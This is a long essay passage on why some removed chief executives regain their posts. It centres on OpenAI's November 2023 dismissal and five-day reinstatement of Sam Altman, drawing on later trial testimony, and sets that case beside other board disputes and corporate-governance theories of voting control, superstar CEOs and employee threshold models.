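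George Zimmer, who founded the American menswear chain Men's Wearhouse in 1973 and starred in its television advertisements, had even less leverage. He had stepped down as chief executive in 2011, so he was not strictly a founder chief executive when the board dismissed him as executive chairman in June 2013. He owned about 3.5 per cent of the shares. Zimmer said the board wanted to silence his concerns about the company's direction. The directors replied that he had demanded a veto over important decisions and found it hard to accept that he was no longer in charge. Many customers complained online, and some promised to buy their suits elsewhere, but the employees did not walk out. A boycott would also have taken much longer to hurt the company than one against a grocer, because people buy suits far less often than groceries. Zimmer left the board within days and later started other clothing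 businesses.

### Boards that answer to no shareholders

The organisations closest to OpenAI in legal form are those whose boards nobody could buy out or outvote with shares. One is Project Veritas, a conservative American group known for undercover videos, which James O'Keefe founded. In February 2023 its board put him on leave after employees complained about how he treated them and directors questioned his spending. He left on 20 February, saying that the board had stripped him of his authority, while the board maintained that it had not fired him. Some employees had therefore helped bring about his departure, and the revolt against it came mainly from followers and donors.

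O'Keefe launched a new organisation, O'Keefe Media Group, in March. His supporters could follow him there, so they had little reason to press the old board to take him back. The removal held, but it badly damaged Project Veritas, which laid off most of its staff and suspended operations that September.

Habitat for Humanity came through a similar split far better. Millard Fuller founded the housebuilding charity with his wife, Linda, in 1976, and its board dismissed them both in January 2005. A former employee had complained about Fuller's conduct, but he denied the allegation and an investigation did not find enough proof. The board instead accused him of making divisive public comments. Many volunteers and some local branches protested. The Fullers started another housing charity that year, now called the Fuller Center for Housing, but most branches stayed with Habitat. Fuller never returned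 and died in 2009.

The University of Virginia did reinstate its president, Teresa Sullivan. She was a hired leader who had been in office for less than two years when she announced her resignation on 10 June 2012. The head of the governing board, Helen Dragas, had told her privately that the board had the votes to remove her, although the full board had not met to discuss it. Professors passed a vote of no confidence in the board, most of the deans called for Sullivan's return, some donors threatened to stop giving, and a well-known computer scientist, William Wulf, resigned. Senior academics could find posts at other universities, but seldom within weeks, and no single employer was ready to take them all. The university also had no weekly loss comparable to Market Basket's, because students were on their summer break and any damage to recruitment or donations would have shown up much later.

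The university's board, however, answered to Virginia's governor, who appoints its members. On 22 June Governor Bob McDonnell told them to settle the matter at their next meeting or he would ask all of them to resign. He did not say how they should vote. On 26 June, sixteen days after the announcement, they voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan. Her resignation was not due to take effect until August, so the board had little to undo. McDonnell reappointed Dragas to the board a few days later, so she and Sullivan had to keep working together. Sullivan remained president until 2018.

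## How OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman was reversed in five days

OpenAI had no governor who could threaten to replace its directors, as Virginia's governor had done, and Altman had no shareholder votes to remove them with. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars and many employees held equity, but their stakes were in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary and gave them no say in who sat on the nonprofit's board. The board held out from Friday 17 November 2023 until the night of Tuesday 21 November.

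Much of the inside detail comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders and Microsoft of betraying its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The jury did not decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman, but by then the main participants had testified about the dismissal under oath.

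### The case the directors put together

The move against Altman began with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founder and director. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He saw no way to do it while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession for different reasons.

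Six directors remained. Two of them, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran the company together. The others were Sutskever and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Toner testified that the process leading to Altman's removal started when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about him, according to Robertson and Lopatto's trial coverage in The Verge. The independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman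 because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions.

Sutskever later admitted to OpenAI's lawyer that he had checked very little of this. He had not spoken to several of the people whose treatment he described, and said it hadn't occurred to him because he fully believed what Murati told him. But Murati has since confirmed some of it under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review.

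The directors had considered milder steps. In *How did a CEO removed over a "lack of trust" return to the board?* (2026), the Chinese business magazine China Entrepreneur retells the account in *Empire of AI*, a book for which the journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people. Toner suggested setting Altman specific goals and reviewing his progress after 12 months. Sutskever answered that Altman would meet the goals but the management problems would remain.

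A quarrel about Toner made the others trust Altman less. She had co-written a paper observing that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT increased the competitive pressure on other AI companies, while its rival Anthropic had held back its own chatbot. Altman objected to a director making such criticism. In Hao's account, Altman told Sutskever that another director agreed Toner should leave the board, and that director denied having said so. Sutskever had also thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and had at one point supported asking Toner to go.

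No single incident led the board to remove Altman. "The board reached the point where they couldn't believe what Sam told them," someone familiar with its thinking told The Irish Times (2023). This may have been a sound reason to dismiss a chief executive, but it was hard to explain to 770 employees who had not seen the memo.

### Friday and the weekend

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field, in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. They told Murati by video that evening.

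On Friday, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was being fired and that an announcement was about to appear. The directors wrote in the announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. OpenAI also announced that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

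About two hours after the announcement, OpenAI held an all-staff meeting. Murati read out a question from employees about whether a specific event had led to the decision. In Hao's account, Sutskever replied that he couldn't go into details and suggested employees read the announcement again.

Over the weekend the directors briefly considered handing control of OpenAI to a rival. Sutskever testified that on Saturday, or possibly Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, and was very unhappy about the idea. As he remembers it, the other directors were much more open to it, and Toner was the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the discussions ended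 almost at once.

The directors were also talking to Altman. The trial exhibits include 78 text messages between him and Murati from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept some arrangement, but that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work and that they needed to prepare for "plan b". Later he asked Murati why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. Altman was describing events in the middle of a negotiation, but D'Angelo's efforts suggest that at least one director was looking for a compromise before the staff letter.

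By then Murati was trying to bring Altman back. She told him D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, although only the board could make him chief executive again. Instead of reinstating him, the directors published a statement standing by their decision, and replaced Murati late on Sunday with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. When Altman asked overnight whether the news was good or bad, Murati answered, "Directionally very bad." She wrote that the directors had explained their reasons to her and were installing a "rando twitch guy". Altman offered to walk away if that would help.

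News that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI unit at Microsoft also came out that night. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* dates the first report to shortly before midnight on Sunday.

### The letter and Sutskever's change of side

On Monday OpenAI's employees sent the directors a letter threatening to quit and join the new Microsoft unit unless the board resigned and took Altman back. The Irish Times reported that 97 per cent of the 770 employees, or about 747 people, had signed by the end of the day. Field puts the eventual total at more than 750.

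Murati's name came first on the letter, although during the night she had told Altman that sending it "wouldn't matter", because the directors didn't care if everyone quit and didn't want him in charge of such powerful technology. By early Monday she was much more hopeful, and told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had signed.

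Asked about a report that he had expected the staff to cheer Altman's dismissal, Sutskever said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". At a meeting after the dismissal, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that these didn't qualify.

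When he testified in person in May 2026, Sutskever said he had changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, meaning a last desperate attempt (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026). He also had a financial reason to want OpenAI to survive, because he owned equity in it. He still holds that equity, which has risen in value since he left, and he believes OpenAI is probably paying his legal fees. He denied worrying about his equity that weekend but, on his lawyer's instructions, would not say how much it was worth.

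The dismissal had left four directors, so even after he signed, the other three could outvote him. But they had lost the insider who had assembled most of their evidence and had personally told Altman he was dismissed. The three were all outsiders, with no daily contact with the staff who were threatening to leave. By late Tuesday night all of them had accepted a deal.

Sutskever can describe what the executives told him and why he changed his mind. But when Musk's lawyer asked why the board had given in, he first asked whether the question was about the board's reasons or his own, so his fear of collapse may not explain why the other three directors gave in. The order of events suggests that the letter mattered a great deal, because the directors were confident enough to install a new chief executive on Sunday but agreed two days later to bring Altman back.

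### The sale of employee shares

The employees had a financial stake in the outcome as well as loyalty to Altman. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them in a tender offer, an invitation to shareholders to sell at a set price. The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (2023) reported that the price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. HRKatha, an Indian publication on human resources, put the April valuation at about $28 billion. Shares worth $500,000 in April would have sold for about $1.5 million in the tender offer.

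The offer was near its end when the board acted. Fortune's *A breakdown of the OpenAI "boardroom coup" that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (2023) says it was due to finish at the beginning of December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected the sale to fail or the price to drop. That night, The Information reported that the sale looked safe again, as staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back. So within a day of the dismissal, people with shares to sell had reason to think their payment depended on Altman's return.

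After Altman returned, the share sale went ahead at the same valuation. The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that the buyers would take up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more. HRKatha reported that staff had until 5 January 2024 to decide. If only current employees had sold, and in equal amounts, $1 billion would have come to about $1.3 million each. A typical employee probably sold less, because former employees and investors could sell too, and long-serving staff presumably held more shares than recent hires.

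The sale helps explain why nearly everyone signed, but it gave them little reason to carry out the threat. If 700 people had moved to Microsoft, the OpenAI shares they hoped to sell would have lost most of their value, so an employee thinking only about money would have wanted to sign and then stay. Money also can't explain why Brockman and the three researchers resigned on the first day, before anyone knew whether there would be a campaign to join.

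Nobody found out how many employees would have left. In a message that OpenAI published on 29 November, Altman told the staff that the company had lost no employees or customers.

### Microsoft's offer and its computers

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to resign more credible. A mass resignation is hard to organise if hundreds of people must each find a new job. Nadella offered to hire everyone at OpenAI to work under Altman, so they could have stayed together at a company that could afford to pay them. The staff of Market Basket had no employer ready to take them all in 2014.

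Nadella told the jury that he had been "pretty surprised" by the dismissal and that somebody on the board should have called OpenAI's largest investor first. He considered it "amateur city". According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*, he asked directors for specifics but could not get clear answers, so he was guessing at their motives when he said there might have been some "jealousies".

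Nadella explained the job offer as a defensive measure. He was worried that many employees would leave, and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a company or going to Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. He had reason to say this, because Musk was also suing Microsoft and wanted to show that it had come to control OpenAI. In the texts from that Sunday, Nadella looks more like a negotiator on Altman's side than an investor protecting himself, since Altman described the two of them turning down D'Angelo's proposal together. In a message on 29 November, Altman also called his return the "primary goal" and thanked Microsoft for being ready to welcome everyone if it failed.

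OpenAI depended on Microsoft for both money and computing power. Microsoft had put in $13 billion over three investments, $10 billion of it in 2023, and had provided custom-built supercomputers and cloud computing. Training and running large AI models takes enormous computing power, and no organisation of OpenAI's size could have replaced that supplier in a few days. If the board had kept Altman out, it would have needed the continued goodwill of Microsoft, which was about to employ him.

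Microsoft depended less on OpenAI. It had a licence to build commercial products from OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 Microsoft employees at OpenAI. If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would have lost its investment but kept the technology and the computers, and probably hired most of the staff. Nadella had told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". At the trial, he said he had been talking about confidence in the technology, which would not have disappeared if OpenAI had collapsed.

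Courthouse News and Piedmont Exedra report no threat to cut off OpenAI's computers in their accounts of Nadella's testimony, and Nadella said he had been reassuring customers that services would continue. He may not have needed to make a threat, because the directors could work out for themselves what it would mean to run OpenAI with few staff and a supplier that wanted a different chief executive. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft is more certain than how much this prospect influenced the directors.

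### What the directors would not say

The board seems to have given much the same sentence about Altman's candour to everyone who asked for an explanation that weekend. Employees didn't know whether he had committed a crime, lost an argument about safety or offended somebody. His supporters could offer their own explanations, and the directors didn't contradict them with facts.

One reason the directors did not publicly explain Altman's dismissal was that the facts would have exposed Murati. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal journalist who wrote a book about Altman, found that they felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence came from Murati because they were relying on her to keep the company calm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarises Hagey's reporting in *OpenAI #12* and thinks Altman deserved to be dismissed, points out that this doesn't explain why the directors were slow to give Murati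 herself their reasons. Her texts show that they had done so by the early hours of Monday, when she was already trying to undo the decision.

The directors kept their plan to dismiss Altman secret for a different reason. They feared he would block the vote, so Murati was the only executive they consulted beforehand, and they did not consult Microsoft. The vote went ahead, but OpenAI's directors were less prepared than Market Basket's were in 2025. They had prepared nobody outside the boardroom to defend the decision and had never given Altman the chance to answer the complaints.

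Sutskever now thinks the process was rushed, and blames the directors' inexperience "in board matters". He was answering questions from OpenAI's lawyer, and OpenAI had an interest in making the old board look careless. But his remark is more credible because he was one of the directors, so he was also criticizing himself.

Toner did not begin to explain the decision publicly until May 2024, six months later, when she said, among other things, that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). More evidence came out at the trial, some of it damaging to Altman. Murati testified that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). If she had told the staff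 this on that Friday afternoon, some of them might have hesitated to sign, though others might still have preferred a difficult manager to none.

### Murati and the missing successor

The directors had no permanent successor ready. They announced a search and predicted a "seamless transition" under Murati, who already ran research, products and safety. Their plan therefore depended on Murati, who had not asked them to dismiss anyone. She had criticised Altman in writing as early as September 2022, complaining of constant panic and changing priorities, but she had apparently shared that document with him. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her.

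Accounts differ on how firmly Murati accepted the interim post. Hao reports that she took it on the Thursday evening and was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft. Toner testified that Murati didn't want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Both accounts may be true if Murati's confidence faded after she saw her colleagues' reaction.

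Murati explained her reversal at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back. She added that she had known at every point that she needed to provide stability and get the team working again. Phoenix Technology's *Former OpenAI CTO recalls Altman's removal* (2026), a Chinese report, relays Bloomberg's account of her remarks.

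Toner saw the same events very differently. She testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the dismissal. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." According to Toner, Murati also seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had helped bring about the dismissal.

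Murati really did fear a collapse at the time. On the Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, or Elon Musk. She wrote this during the crisis, when she had no reason to invent it for a jury. She also knew first-hand how angry the staff were and how determined the directors were. Her claim that the company would have fallen apart is an inference from what she saw, and it assumes that the staff would have carried out their threat.

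Toner could observe that Murati did little to defend the decision, but she could only infer that Murati might have calmed the staff by speaking up. That inference is convenient for a director whose plan had failed, because it shifts some of the blame to Murati from the people who chose her and kept their reasons quiet. Murati, in turn, would rather be remembered for saving OpenAI than for helping to cause the crisis. She doesn't seem to be shielding Altman, since she now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and her testimony about him was unflattering.

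The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI may well have been close to breaking up by Monday, partly because its interim chief executive was leading the campaign against the board. If she had backed the directors on Friday, fewer people might have signed the employees' letter, and Microsoft would have had someone familiar and capable to deal with. But she might also have lost her colleagues' trust within a day and helped the board no more than Shear did.

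Shear had much less chance. He had no prior role at OpenAI and arrived after most of the staff had taken sides. In their letter, the employees complained that the board had acted against the company's interests by replacing Murati with him. He lasted two days and helped negotiate Altman's return. Altman later thanked him for a "key and constructive role" in reaching the settlement.

### The terms of Altman's return

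Under the agreement, Altman got his job back and Brockman also returned, but neither regained his seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained an observer who could attend meetings but not vote. OpenAI announced the outline of the agreement early on Wednesday 22 November and finalized it a week later, twelve days after the dismissal, according to WRAL TechWire.

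Altman also accepted an outside investigation into what had happened. The departing directors had made this a condition of leaving, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker article. Apart from keeping D'Angelo on the board, this was the most they got in return for their seats. People chosen in the settlement would judge the dispute. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the inquiry, and Altman had publicly thanked both for doing "an incredible amount to support the mission" during the crisis. When asked whether he had any reason to doubt their independence, Sutskever said no.

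The committee hired the law firm WilmerHale, which read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that they had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. This matches what Sutskever later said about the staff.

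WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because the board needed no cause to dismiss him. WilmerHale also found that the announcement of 17 November had accurately recounted the directors' reasons, but the summary includes no finding on whether Altman had misled them.

The full findings have never been published. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) refers to an investigation report that OpenAI declined to publish, but according to the summary of the New Yorker article, WilmerHale wrote no report and briefed Taylor and Summers orally. The summary also says that six people close to the inquiry thought it had been designed to limit transparency. These six are anonymous and may include people who had wanted a different result. But without a published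 report, outsiders cannot check how the investigators dealt with Sutskever's memo or Murati's complaints.

After the review, the board declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman rejoined the board along with three other directors, less than four months after losing his seat. He may have regained influence over the board's membership before then. In 2026 the jury saw texts in which he and Nadella discussed possible new directors.

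The two insiders who had supplied most of the case against Altman both left in 2024. Sutskever left in May and started his own AI company, saying he had a new vision that was better suited to a new company. Murati left late that year. Summers resigned from the board in November 2025, after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. By the time of the trial, the nonprofit's board had eight members, including Altman. He was still OpenAI's chief executive in late 2026, three years after the board dismissed him.

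## Theories of when a removed chief executive can force a return

Altman had no votes to use against OpenAI's directors, but he had a reputation as the person behind the company's success, and hundreds of employees said they would follow him to Microsoft. Scholars of chief executive power disagree about which of these sources of power matters most. Some focus on who can replace the directors, and others on whether people believe the leader is irreplaceable or whether enough supporters can threaten to leave together. Most of this work concerns leaders who are still in office, so it needs extending a little before it can be used to predict who will return.

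### Voting control

A founder with voting control can undo a dismissal by replacing the directors. Aran and Pollman point out that this power should, in theory, discourage activist investors from trying to remove such a founder. If votes determine whether a founder can return, those with voting control should return quickly, and the rest should stay out until they can gather enough votes.

William Durant's return to General Motors fits this theory well, because he came back by gathering a majority of the shares. Arthur T. Demoulas regained his job at Market Basket in 2014 when he and his sisters bought out the relatives who had dismissed him. But Travis Kalanick, Adam Neumann, Parker Conrad and John Foley each had enough votes or board seats to resist, and still left for good. Steve Jobs returned to run Apple when he owned almost none of its shares.

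Voting control may help founders mainly by preventing their removal. Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Facebook's parent company, kept his job through a privacy scandal and a fall of more than 50 per cent in the share price. He has said that without voting control he would have been fired "at several points". Founders who lose their jobs despite having the votes are therefore unusual. Their failure to return makes voting control a poor predictor of what happens after a removal, but doesn't prove that it is useless.

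Founders also have a reason not to use their votes, since one who leaves without a public fight can more easily raise money for another company. Kalanick went into "ghost kitchens", which cook only for delivery, Neumann started a residential property business backed by well-known investors, and Foley began selling custom rugs. Aran and Pollman say that ousted founders commonly start new ventures and relatively rarely return, although they don't count either.

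### Belief that nobody else could do the job

*Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023) argues that some "superstar" chief executives have great power over their boards without controlling the votes, because directors, investors and markets believe they are uniquely valuable to the company. The belief gives them power whether or not it is correct. Even directors who care only about shareholders will hesitate to overrule or dismiss a superstar, because they expect the company to lose value if they do, so making the board more independent would not remove their hesitation.

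Reed Hastings held less than 2 per cent of Netflix's shares. Between 2013 and 2020, shareholders gave majority support to 25 proposals on how the company was governed, and Netflix disregarded them. Shareholders punished some of the other directors but kept re-electing Hastings. Netflix agreed to a more conventional arrangement only in early 2022, which Hamdani and Kastiel connect with a sharp fall in its share price. Oracle's shareholders similarly voted against the pay of its founder, Larry Ellison, six years in a row but re-elected him to the board at the same meetings.

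This kind of power is limited by how much value people think the chief executive adds. Hamdani and Kastiel give the example of a chief executive whom people credit with 5 per cent of the value of a $100 billion company, or $5 billion. Shareholders would tolerate misconduct that they expected to cost $3 billion, but not $6 billion. The power also ends when people stop believing in the leader, even if the leader has done nothing wrong.

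John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's, went over this limit. He owned almost 30 per cent of the company and starred in its advertisements. In November 2017 he criticised the National Football League's handling of players' protests during the national anthem. The shares fell 11 per cent, and he soon lost his job as chief executive. In July 2018 he resigned as chair after Forbes reported that he had made offensive remarks on a conference call, and the shares rose 11 per cent that day. The board then adopted a "poison pill", a defence that stopped him from building a larger stake.

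Hamdani and Kastiel write about how leaders keep power, not how they regain it, but their argument implies that a removal should hold if investors had already lost faith in the leader, as they had in Schnatter. If investors still have faith in the leader, the removal costs them money and gives them a reason to demand a reversal. A falling share price is not enough to force a return, though. Shares in the carmakers Nissan and Renault dropped by a third in the period after Carlos Ghosn, who ran their alliance, was arrested in 2018, and he never got his job back. The price may have fallen because of the scandal as well as his absence, and directors could hardly reinstate someone facing criminal charges.

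Hamdani and Kastiel draw on the German sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished authority based on rules, tradition, and charisma. Charismatic authority comes from followers' belief that a leader has extraordinary gifts. A board's authority comes from rules, so it can vote a leader out of office but cannot end followers' belief in that leader by a vote. Weber also held that charisma depends on recognition, so a leader loses it when followers stop believing.

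The comparison fits some supporters better than others. An investor who thinks a founder adds 5 per cent to the share price is making a forecast, and will stop supporting the founder when a better forecast replaces it. Employees who have worked with the founder for years may feel something closer to what Weber described, and may keep believing in the founder after the investors have given up.

### Measuring charisma before the outcome

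If a leader's return is itself the evidence of charisma, charisma can never be proved wrong as the explanation for the return. Hamdani and Kastiel admit that superstars are hard to identify "in real time", and say there is no precise definition. A Delaware judge nevertheless quoted their article in January 2024, according to University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025). She was explaining why she considered Elon Musk to have controlled Tesla when it awarded him a huge pay package, although he held far less than half of the shares.

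CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (2025) credits the finance researchers Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate with first studying superstar chief executives, whom they identified by awards from business magazines. Hamdani and Kastiel cite a later study which found that shareholders were more likely to side with management when the chief executive had won such an award. Researchers who use awards as a measure can exclude any given after the removal, because awards are dated. But magazines tend to honour people whose companies have just done well, which makes it hard to separate belief in the leader from satisfaction with the results.

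A leader's sudden absence may be better evidence of how much a company depends on that person. Studies of founders' deaths show how much a company can suffer, but those founders could not return. A hospital stay lets investors see how a company does while its leader is temporarily away, and researchers have measured company performance during such stays. Private companies have no daily share price, so a researcher would need another measure, such as a staff survey from before the dispute. Some companies also disclose in official filings that they depend heavily on one person, as Tesla did about Musk, although lawyers include many such warnings as a precaution.

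A proper test would require choosing one of these measures in advance, applying it to a long list of removed chief executives, including forgotten ones, and comparing how often high and low scorers returned.

### Threats to leave together

An employee who thinks of resigning in protest has to guess what colleagues will do. Someone who leaves alone gives up a salary and may have little effect on the company. If half the staff are going, the company may not survive, and the people worth working with will be somewhere else. Each person's reason to leave therefore grows with the number of others they expect to leave. An outside employer that offers to hire everyone reduces what each of them would lose by leaving.

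Sociologists describe this with threshold models, which Mark Granovetter introduced in 1978. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. The table illustrates this with an invented company of 100 employees, divided into five groups.

| Employees in group | Others they must expect to leave before they will | The same, if another employer offers to hire everyone | Names they must see on a letter before they sign |
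|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| 30 | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | never leave | never leave | never sign |

With no letter and no outside offer, the ten most committed employees leave and 20 more follow. The next 30 people would need to see 40 departures, so the walkout stops at 30. With the outside offer, they need to see only 30, so they leave too, and another 30 people then join them. The offer lowered nobody's threshold by more than 15 departures, but it tripled the number who left, from 30 to 90.

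A public letter can set off a larger walkout even without an offer. In one example, employees expect 30 colleagues to leave, but then a letter gradually collects 90 signatures. They don't have to believe every signatory. If they expect at least 40 to go, those who were waiting for 40 will leave too, and their departure will persuade those who were waiting for 55. If they think only 30 of the signatories mean it, the walkout stops at 30 as before. The same group could end up with 30 or 90 departures, depending on what its members expect of each other.

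Signing a letter that threatens resignation has a much lower expected cost than resigning, because the signatory has to act only if the board refuses. Suppose that leaving would cost an employee $100,000 in lost pay and shares. The employee thinks the board has an 80 per cent chance of giving in, and would carry out the threat half the time if it didn't. The expected cost of signing is then $10,000 (20 per cent × 50 per cent × $100,000). This cost falls further as more employees sign, because the board becomes more likely to give in and less able to punish any one signatory.

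For the same reason, directors can't tell from a letter how many employees would actually leave. The model also doesn't predict whose side the staff will take. Aran and Pollman discuss employee pressure mainly as a force against founders, because a technology company cannot easily keep a leader who has lost the faith of hard-to-replace staff. At Uber, employees' protests added to the pressure on Kalanick to resign. A threat to leave can force a return only if the staff want the leader back, so the kind of belief that Hamdani and Kastiel describe also matters.

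### The board's side of the decision

Unless someone replaces the directors, only they can reverse the dismissal. They can decide whether to do so by comparing the loss they expect from departures with the value they place on keeping the leader out. Suppose the directors of the invented company value the removal at $50 million. They think nobody will leave if the leader returns. Otherwise, they expect to lose either 90 employees, which would cost $100 million, or 30, which would cost $20 million. If they see a 25 per cent chance of the larger walkout, the expected loss is $40 million, and they should keep the leader out. If an outside job offer raises that chance to 75 per cent, the expected loss is $80 million, and they should reinstate the leader.

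A charity's directors may care about things that are hard to put in dollars, but they face the same choice. Some may value the removal so highly that no number of departures would change their minds.

Directors presumably made a rough version of this comparison before they dismissed the chief executive, so something must have changed if they reverse the decision. The reaction may be worse than they expected, or they may come to doubt their reasons. Market Basket's directors had planned for a walkout before they suspended Demoulas in 2025, so a hostile reaction was less likely to surprise them.

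Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, used how rarely directors of large American companies dismiss chief executives to estimate how costly they think a dismissal is. In his model, a board hires a chief executive without knowing how able that person is, then gradually learns more from profits and other signs, such as changes in market share. At each point, the board either keeps the chief executive or pays to replace them with someone whose ability is also uncertain. If dismissals cost little, boards would dismiss many more people than they do. Taylor calculated how high the cost would have to be for the boards in his model to fire only about 2 per cent of chief executives a year, the average between 1970 and 2006.

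He concluded that the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. In Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's journal, he put the average perceived cost at about $1.3 billion. About $300 million of this is a real cost to the company, including severance pay, search fees and disruption. He calls the other $1 billion entrenchment, a cost that only directors feel, such as the stress of the change or the loss of a friend. It may also reflect directors who care more about working with someone they like than about shareholders' returns. Without entrenchment, the model's boards would fire 13 per cent of chief executives a year, and shareholder value would rise by 3 per cent.

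The $1 billion is inferred as the amount needed to make the model match the firing rate, so it depends on counting firings correctly. Taylor relied on press reports and did not count people who moved to another post as fired. Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011) quotes his warning that this "probably underestimates the rate of forced CEO turnover". Under his rules, Eric Schmidt's move from chief executive to executive chair of Google would have counted as voluntary. Founders often become chair when they give up the top job, so the method may miss more forced departures among them.

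Other research suggests that the undercount could be large. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2017) estimated that 38 to 55 per cent of all departures would not have happened if the company had performed well. *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* (Lyman, 2025) used data in which almost 12 per cent of chief executives left each year and companies fired 3 per cent. Applying Jenter and Lewellen's range to Lyman's departures would put the removal rate at roughly 4.5 to 6.5 per cent a year. If boards remove chief executives that often, they must find it less costly than Taylor's figures imply.

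Even so, Lyman reached a similar conclusion with a related model and data up to 2019. He estimated that replacing a chief executive costs a company about 0.7 per cent of its assets, but that boards behave as if it costs 4.4 per cent. For a company with $2.2 billion of assets, the median in his sample, the actual cost is about $15 million and the perceived cost about $97 million. Having more independent directors reduced the perceived cost only slightly. Taylor, however, found almost no entrenchment among the larger half of S&P 500 companies, perhaps because their directors have public reputations to protect.

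If directors act only when the case for removal outweighs such large perceived drawbacks, modest bad news afterwards shouldn't change their minds, so most removals should hold. Many of those drawbacks give the board no reason to reverse a dismissal, because reinstating the chief executive won't recover search fees or spare directors the unpleasantness of the first decision. A return can still prevent future losses, such as the departure of senior managers.

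These models leave out much that matters in founders' cases. In Taylor's model, a dismissed chief executive never returns, and boards dismiss executives for lack of ability, not because they distrust them. Neither Taylor nor Lyman gives a separate estimate for founders.

### Conditions to look for

The table lists what an observer could check in a real case. The last row covers how the directors themselves weigh the downsides of each option, which matters whenever they keep their seats.

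| Explanation | Reinstatement is more likely if | The removal is more likely to hold if |
|---|---|---|
| Voting control | The founder has, or can quickly gather, enough votes to elect most of the directors | The founder lacks the votes, has sold them or has signed away the right to use them |
| Perceived indispensability | Awards, filings or earlier absences had already shown unusual dependence on the leader, and the shares fall on news of the removal | Investors and staff had lost faith beforehand, or the leader's conduct costs more than the leader is thought to add |
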